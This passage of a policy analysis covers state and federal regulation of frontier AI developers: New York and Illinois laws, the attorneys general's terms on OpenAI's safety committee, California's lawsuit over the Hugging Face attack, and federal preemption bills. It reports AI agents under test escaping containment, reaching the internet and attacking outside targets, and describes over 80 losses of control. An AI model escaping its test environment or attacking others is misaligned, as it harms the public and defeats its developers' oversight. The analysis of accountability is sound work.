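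The four violations in the earlier example could cost $10 million in New York or Illinois, less than two days' sales of the new model. New York's legislature originally approved maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Under that version, the four violations could have cost $100 million, enough to make an 18-day wait worthwhile for a developer certain to be punished. The final law lowered the penalties and dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

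New York's main advantage is its regulator. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and its new AI office can write regulations. Those regulations may add reporting and publication duties, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. So the office might be able to get information about incidents like the 2026 test escapes without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. Developers will also need people who can predict what the office will do, as companies once needed people who could predict what the FTC would do.

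Large developers have begun to treat the three laws as a common standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to meet all three laws, Crowell & Moring reported. The standard may not last, since a bill in Congress would override parts of all three, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that these audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. Developers will also pay their own auditors, as companies under FTC orders paid their privacy assessors,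 though Illinois forbids making the payment depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, also requires the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. An auditor could report that a head of safety has no say over release dates. Within 30 days, the company would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, which its board, its investors and the attorney general could read.

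## State attorneys general: OpenAI's restructuring and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general can act against AI developers without a law like SB 53. Voters in most states, including California and Delaware, elect their attorney general, who is the state's chief law officer. In 2025 the attorneys general of those two states used their power over charities to obtain binding terms on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under general laws on business practices and public nuisances. State officials had concluded, however, that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

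### Charity law and consumer law

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The people meant to benefit usually can't go to court to enforce this, so the attorney general does it for them. In OpenAI's case, the beneficiary is all of humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California both had a say in what it did with its assets.

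State attorneys general can't use this power against the other large frontier developers, because no charity controls them. Consumer protection law, however, applies to every business. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices, so the state can sue over a breach of another law, harmful conduct, or statements likely to deceive the public. The FTC could bring a similar deception case, but unlike California it generally can't seek a fine for a first violation.

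### The approval OpenAI needed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, more than 50 organisations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to halt the plan until he had protected the nonprofit's assets, which they valued at up to $300 billion.

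In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, a decision it said it made after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Later that month OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that it had complied fully with the law. The letter did not address the petitioners' arguments about the extent of his authority and whether California or Delaware law applied. The two sides reached an agreement, so no court settled those questions.

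The attorneys general could have asked a court to stop the restructuring, or to make the nonprofit demand more for what it was giving up. Even if they had lost, a case that lasted past the end of 2025 could have cost OpenAI $20 billion in funding. A round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by then. The lost funding would have been more than 30 times the maximum European fine for the hypothetical company in the earlier calculations.

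Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, also used the review to raise issues beyond the price of charitable assets. After parents blamed ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide, the two sent OpenAI a joint letter about the product's effects on children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. In the final terms, OpenAI committed to continue reducing risks to teenagers.

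### What the terms say about the safety committee

Bonta's office signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on the Safety and Security Committee:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information that the board regularly gets.
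- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
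- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes a material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware obtained largely the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board.

These terms would help the safety team in the earlier example, which wanted a month's delay. The committee could order the delay without showing that the model had crossed a threshold, and the company's directors could not lawfully weigh $164 million in lost sales against it. The directors could still argue that a quick release served the mission, for instance by keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead.

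Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC is the closest comparison, and it protected different people.

| | Facebook's order, 2019 | OpenAI's agreement with California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Oversees privacy | Oversees safety and security |
| Who may sit on it | Independent directors | Only the chair must stay off the company's board |
| Removing a member | Needs a two-thirds majority | No special protection |
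| Power over a launch | None stated, but staff must review privacy risks first | Can halt the release |
| Protection for staff | Only the committee can dismiss compliance officers | None |
| If the company breaks the terms | Civil penalties | A dispute in San Francisco's Superior Court, with no set penalty |

OpenAI's committee has more power over a product than Facebook's does, but the people who advise it have less protection. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee that former colleagues had become afraid to speak up (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). The agreement gives the committee no say over such dismissals.

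The agreement has no end date, and OpenAI can't terminate it without the attorney general's consent. But the nonprofit controls the company only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up. Bonta would get at least 21 days' notice of a change of control. His promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having told him every material fact. In theory he could reopen the matter if it hadn't, but few managers will expect a state to undo the restructuring of a company in which investors have since put more than $100 billion.

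### Two delayed releases

OpenAI's board had already given the committee most of its powers in September 2024, and the agreement with the attorneys general describes the committee's approval right as "consistent with current practice". Outside pressure made this existing body harder to weaken, added the rule on shareholders' interests, and kept the committee under a nonprofit that might otherwise have lost control of the company. OpenAI's explanation for its change of plan in May 2025 is good evidence that the attorneys general made a difference. Their intervention is probably the most direct case since 2023 of regulators strengthening a safety body inside a frontier developer.

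Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would keep the nonprofit independent but got no reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

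Weissman's objection became harder to defend in May 2026. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Sworn testimony that a safety body at a frontier developer delayed releases is rare, and the public has this testimony only because of a lawsuit.

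Kolter's testimony doesn't show that the attorneys general caused the delays. The committee had already held the power to delay for a year before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in its September review that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee used this power. A company that accepts every request for delay may respect its committee, or the committee may request only delays that do the company little harm.

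The same review found several weaknesses:

- The committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. The agreement requires the company to provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs.
- Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.
- OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the document did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.
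- Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether managers had told the committee about the warning signs of May and June, before the Hugging Face attack.

The committee's authority covers safety and security during development as well as at release, so it could have intervened when agents first escaped from their test environment. But a part-time committee depends on managers to tell it about such incidents, and on 27 June on-call staff decided to let the test continue.

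On 9 September Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, announced that he was joining the committee and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and he doubts that the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment satisfies the requirement for a second independent director, which fell due in late October.

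In spring 2026, a coalition that included the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, also asked Bonta to check, before OpenAI sold shares to the public, whether the company was keeping its commitments under the agreement. A stock market listing could again give the attorneys general leverage, because OpenAI would want to complete it quickly. After the listing, they would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

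### From letters to a lawsuit

The states first responded to the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, when a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter asking for more information, according to City & State PA (2026). They argued that OpenAI had tested its technology irresponsibly and that similar conduct could put the public at serious risk, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

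Reports differ on when California's formal investigation began. Most date Bonta's announcement to September, and a Politico story about it had appeared by 6 September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. That day he also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*).

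Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. He sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena and less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. European data protection authorities have often taken years to reach that stage.

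Bonta may have sued early partly to get evidence. In a civil case, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. Regular meetings had not been enough, although the 2025 agreement requires senior OpenAI managers to be available to Bonta's office every quarter and to provide timely information about the company's operations.

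### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's rules on public nuisance on its first page, but not SB 53. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice under the first of these. SB 53 by itself provides only for fines, while the two older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works.

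One of Bonta's two main arguments is that OpenAI misled people. It had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but the state alleges that it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This argument could cover far more than the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain considers that May 2026 document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, one that largely applies to models released to outsiders. Under consumer law, a court can also hold OpenAI to what it said in the Preparedness Framework or in a blog post.

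The other argument is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with a right shared by a whole community. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that a "rogue" AI surprised its makers. He says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and then ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

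The state also claims that the problem is much larger than the public knew. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the targets included foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. OpenAI may have good reasons for the gap, since some losses of control may have harmed nobody outside the company, but the state can't judge that until it sees the details.

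OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. It is less useful against the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI should have expected a danger that every lab recognises.

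The nuisance argument is the less conventional of the two, though California courts have accepted it against a large industry before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance case against makers of opioid painkillers. OpenAI can argue that a court can't order it to end the July attack because the attack is already over. Bonta would reply that the testing continues.

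No judge had ruled on any of this by early December. Bonta wrote in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What OpenAI could lose

California's lawsuit over the attack seeks $2,500 per violation each from the company and the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee safety. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than two hours of sales of the fictional company's new model.

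Courts can count violations very differently in a case about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty treated each marketing communication as a violation, at $1,250 each. For a penalty to equal the cost of the month's delay, a court would have to find about 66,000 violations at the full $2,500 each. That is possible for a product with millions of users in the state, if the court accepts that each of them saw a misleading promise. A 5% chance of a $302 million penalty has an expected cost of about $15 million, which justifies a delay of less than three days.

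Bonta also wants restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits would be hard to calculate because a failed internal test generates no revenue.

A court order could cost much more. Suppose the invented company's managers see a one-in-four chance that a judge will forbid hacking tests until an outside expert approves the test environment, which would delay their next model by three months. If three months of sales are worth $500 million, the expected cost is $125 million, enough to justify a delay of about 23 days to avoid the order. If the safety team could build an environment that the expert would approve in advance, it could claim credit for avoiding most of that cost. Such an order could also name an officer responsible for containment or require regular audits, as the FTC's privacy orders did, although Bonta has not publicly specified such terms.

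### Safety staff as witnesses

Much of the case will likely depend on what OpenAI's employees knew and when they knew it. The lead paint companies were liable because of what they knew. Judges must also consider whether a violation was wilful when they set penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Much of the evidence of what employees knew comes from safety staff, whose job is to find out what might go wrong.

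The complaint already contains one example, a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. Christiano used the same words when he joined the committee. In another example, from Musk's trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness, asked to assume this was true, said no board could accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra.

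Suppose a researcher writes to managers that agents under test are reaching the internet and the run should stop. If the managers stop it, the message is evidence that the company was careful, but if they continue and the agents attack someone, it may become the state's best evidence against the company. A manager who understands this will either act on the warning or write down a good reason for not acting, and either is better than ignoring it. Before a lawsuit like California's, a manager could overrule the researcher and expect that nobody outside the company would ever read the exchange.

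The same manager could instead ask staff to raise such concerns by telephone. But companies can only avoid written records to a limited extent, because agent transcripts and monitoring alerts exist whether or not anyone writes an email, and destroying them after a subpoena can be a crime. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also require developers to document certain risks and incidents, so a company that stopped keeping records to protect itself in one court could break the law elsewhere. A company could still lose, without breaking any law, the written record of informal doubts that researchers mention before they have proof, such as a remark that agents seem to be talking to each other.

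Bonta's two arguments also give managers different incentives. A company can guard against a deception claim by promising less, but that does not protect it from a nuisance claim, which depends on whether the testing endangers the public. If Bonta won on nuisance, developers' safety teams would have a legal argument for better containment, including for models the company never intends to release.

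### Other states and other companies

Florida sued OpenAI before California did. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the suit on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and named Altman personally as a defendant. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children, but Uthmeier also accuses OpenAI of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" (SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). OpenAI's safety staff could therefore become witnesses in two states. The company also faced more than one demand for documents about hacking, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described Bonta's subpoena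 in October as the most recent.

Before suing OpenAI, Bonta had opened an investigation into another frontier developer, xAI, in January 2026, after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. In February he announced an AI oversight unit within his office. Eight state lawyers besides Bonta appear on the complaint against OpenAI. They can handle a lawsuit, but the state will need to hire engineers or expert witnesses to explain to a judge what a secure test environment looks like.

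Managers can't count on an election to end this pressure, because it comes from both parties. Uthmeier and Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday are Republicans, and Bonta and Jennings are Democrats. Each can sue independently, so a company that settles with one attorney general may still have to satisfy another who has a different idea of adequate containment.

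## The US federal government: attempts to override state AI laws

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois will affect a company's plans only if managers expect the laws to last. Since 2025, President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill and an executive order. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had overridden a state law on frontier models. But federal pressure helped stop a bill in Utah, and Colorado weakened its AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it in court.

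### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state law by passing a law that forbids states to regulate a subject. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for instance because a company could not obey both. An agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency that power. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier models that could conflict with SB 53. A court could still strike down a state law for violating the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech.

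An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so it can tell the Justice Department to sue a state but can't itself block the state's law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force doesn't alter any company's legal duties. Those duties change only if the department sues and a court blocks the law, which can take a long time.

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order immediately, and Trump cancelled the one that had placed the first binding federal duty on frontier developers. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. Wilfully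 withholding information under that part of the Act is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

The reporting duty began in January 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a regulation to make the reports quarterly. A safety team that had won extra staff to prepare the reports would have lost its legal argument for those staff within a year.

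### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill would have banned states from enforcing most of their laws regulating AI for ten years, without setting any federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a late attempt to shorten it to five years failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

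Opposition to preemption is weaker than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who helped lead the opposition to the ban, released a draft bill in March 2026 that would override some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

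In November 2025 Trump called for preemption again, and Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Republicans in Congress had persuaded Trump to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for a bill that could carry the measure. Opponents of preemption included state lawmakers from both parties, parents, unions and faith leaders.

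### What the December 2025 order has achieved

Trump signed the order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department was due to identify those laws by 11 March. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January, complaining of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

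The Justice Department's first target was Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act tried to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

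The lawsuit probably made Colorado's legislators more willing to compromise, but they had already postponed the law once, and efforts to amend it were under way before xAI sued.

The federal arguments against Colorado's law would not help much against SB 53. The Justice Department alleged that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some measures to promote diversity. SB 53 contains no such rules. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law could preempt rules like Colorado's by implication, and EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be an odd target for the FTC's theory, because the FTC itself enforces a ban on deception.

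As of early December, the task force does not appear to have sued California over SB 53. It could argue that the law compels speech by requiring companies to publish information, or that it lets one state burden a national market. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, so the government would struggle to argue that the industry cannot tolerate the law. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on training data.

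The federal government has found it easier to stop new state AI laws than to remove existing ones. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill much like SB 53. HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Despite the White House's opposition to the bill, its author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

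### The June 2026 draft: federal duties in exchange for state laws

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people and businesses used the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

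Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or pay up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could also have enforced these rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented the draft as raising the leading state laws to a national standard.

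The draft would also have given CAISI, the government's testing unit, $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. But IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over releases. The draft would have protected contractors as well as employees who reported violations. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, two of its three main sections on frontier developers would have expired after three years. A head of safety who had hired auditors and risk specialists to comply would then have had to justify their jobs again.

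Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge many state laws in court. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its sweeping preemption.

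### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the June draft's sections on frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The new version narrowed the preemption of state laws, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed it, according to Capitol Releases.

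The bill uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's AI spending and revenue. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to follow a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The largest developers, with $10 billion in AI spending and $5 billion in revenue, would need a licensed verification organisation to assess their safeguards continuously.

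| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Outside audits | None | Yes | Yes |
| Government power to halt a model | None | None | Temporary emergency orders |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on risk | Employees and contractors | None |
| Enforced by | California's attorney general | Federal government and state attorneys general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
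| Effect on state laws | Not applicable | Bars laws on model development for three years | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Replaced by later bills | Awaiting a rewrite |

The bill would give safety teams a more useful standard than SB 53 does. The verification organisation would judge whether a company's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That judgement requires estimating how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, which is the safety team's job. Managers could claim enormous benefits for every model, but the organisation would see unredacted records. It could also lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. It would therefore have good reason to put a safety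 team's objection in writing.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law does. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model even if no one is killed or injured. If OpenAI's models exceeded the computing threshold, the company would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the bill.

For the invented company, a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. At a 5% chance of punishment, the expected cost is about $18 million, enough to justify a delay of just over three days. At the same chance, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would justify a delay of 13 minutes. To justify the month's delay that the safety team wanted, managers would have to put the chance of punishment for the year-long violation at 45%.

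### Orders to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the secretary made a fresh finding. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep the invented company's model off the market for 135 days, losing it about $740 million in sales. A developer that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, nearly twice what the model earns in a day. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

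In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Anthropic said the department did not specify the national security concern. Under the bill, an order would have to describe the dangerous conduct, set the conditions for lifting the restriction and explain any fix that would remove the risk. The secretary would publish final orders, with redactions. Safety teams could study those orders, as privacy officers once studied FTC settlements, and tell managers which safeguards had failed to satisfy the government.

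The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised directives, but also limit what the government could do about smaller dangers. The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is almost the same as SB 53's, so a model that could break into thousands of small businesses might never meet it.

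### What would have survived in the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adopting or enforcing any law that placed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the act targeted. A state could have argued that a law passed before the federal one was not "new", but managers would have had to wait for a court to decide whether that was right.

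The bill spared general laws that don't target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it would probably have survived even if SB 53's reporting duties had not. SB 53's whistleblower chapter also had a reasonable chance of surviving, since it falls outside the three areas. Its survival would have mattered because the bill itself gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

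State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, but with less independence than California's attorney general has now. If the US attorney general had sued the same company over the same violations of the verification rules, the state's case would have paused until the federal case ended. A lenient federal settlement might then have ended the state's case permanently.

### The bills after the midterms

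The proposals became tougher on developers in the autumn. In September, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill with daily penalties, which would at least avoid SB 53's uncertainty about how to count a violation that lasts for months. In a letter published that month by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The coalition cited the summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers.

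The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Two weeks later, on 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the bill does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The wording matters because somebody has to decide which law protects more. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but its law lacks California's whistleblower protections.

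Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline on the same day as Trahan's summary.
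- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluated advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The licence would be the strongest of these measures for a safety team, because a developer would lose sales every day until the regulator approved its model, and it would need the people who tested the model to get that approval.

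None of these bills had become law. Any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. He wants a national standard that replaces state laws, while the Democrats who will control the agenda are moving towards one that leaves the stronger state laws in place. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard is possible. They also report a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the elections, which they link to the new political landscape. If they are right, investors took the prospect of regulation by Congress more seriously than they took Facebook's 2019 fine.

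Meanwhile, the administration has kept acting without a statute. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues wrote that Schiff's licence would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. No federal law requires developers to hire the auditors, so a later president could drop the demand as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's reporting duty.

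### Where the developers stood

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers work voluntarily with a federal body on testing and security in return for protection from state rules on frontier models. This would have replaced binding state laws with a federal partnership that a company could leave. The 2026 bills would require far more of developers, and OpenAI's position has since changed. It later endorsed the Illinois law and proposed a broader SB 53.

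Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times in June 2025 and argued for a federal transparency standard. The company did not oppose all preemption, but it wanted to keep the state laws until a federal one existed.

The two sides also financed rival political committees. Leading the Future, which wants one national standard instead of differing state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees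 to influence state elections.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, made an economic argument for overriding state AI laws. In November 2025 it estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate rested on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also has little bearing on SB 53, which covers only a handful of companies and doesn't restrict the businesses that use their models.

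### Whether the prospect of cancellation matters now

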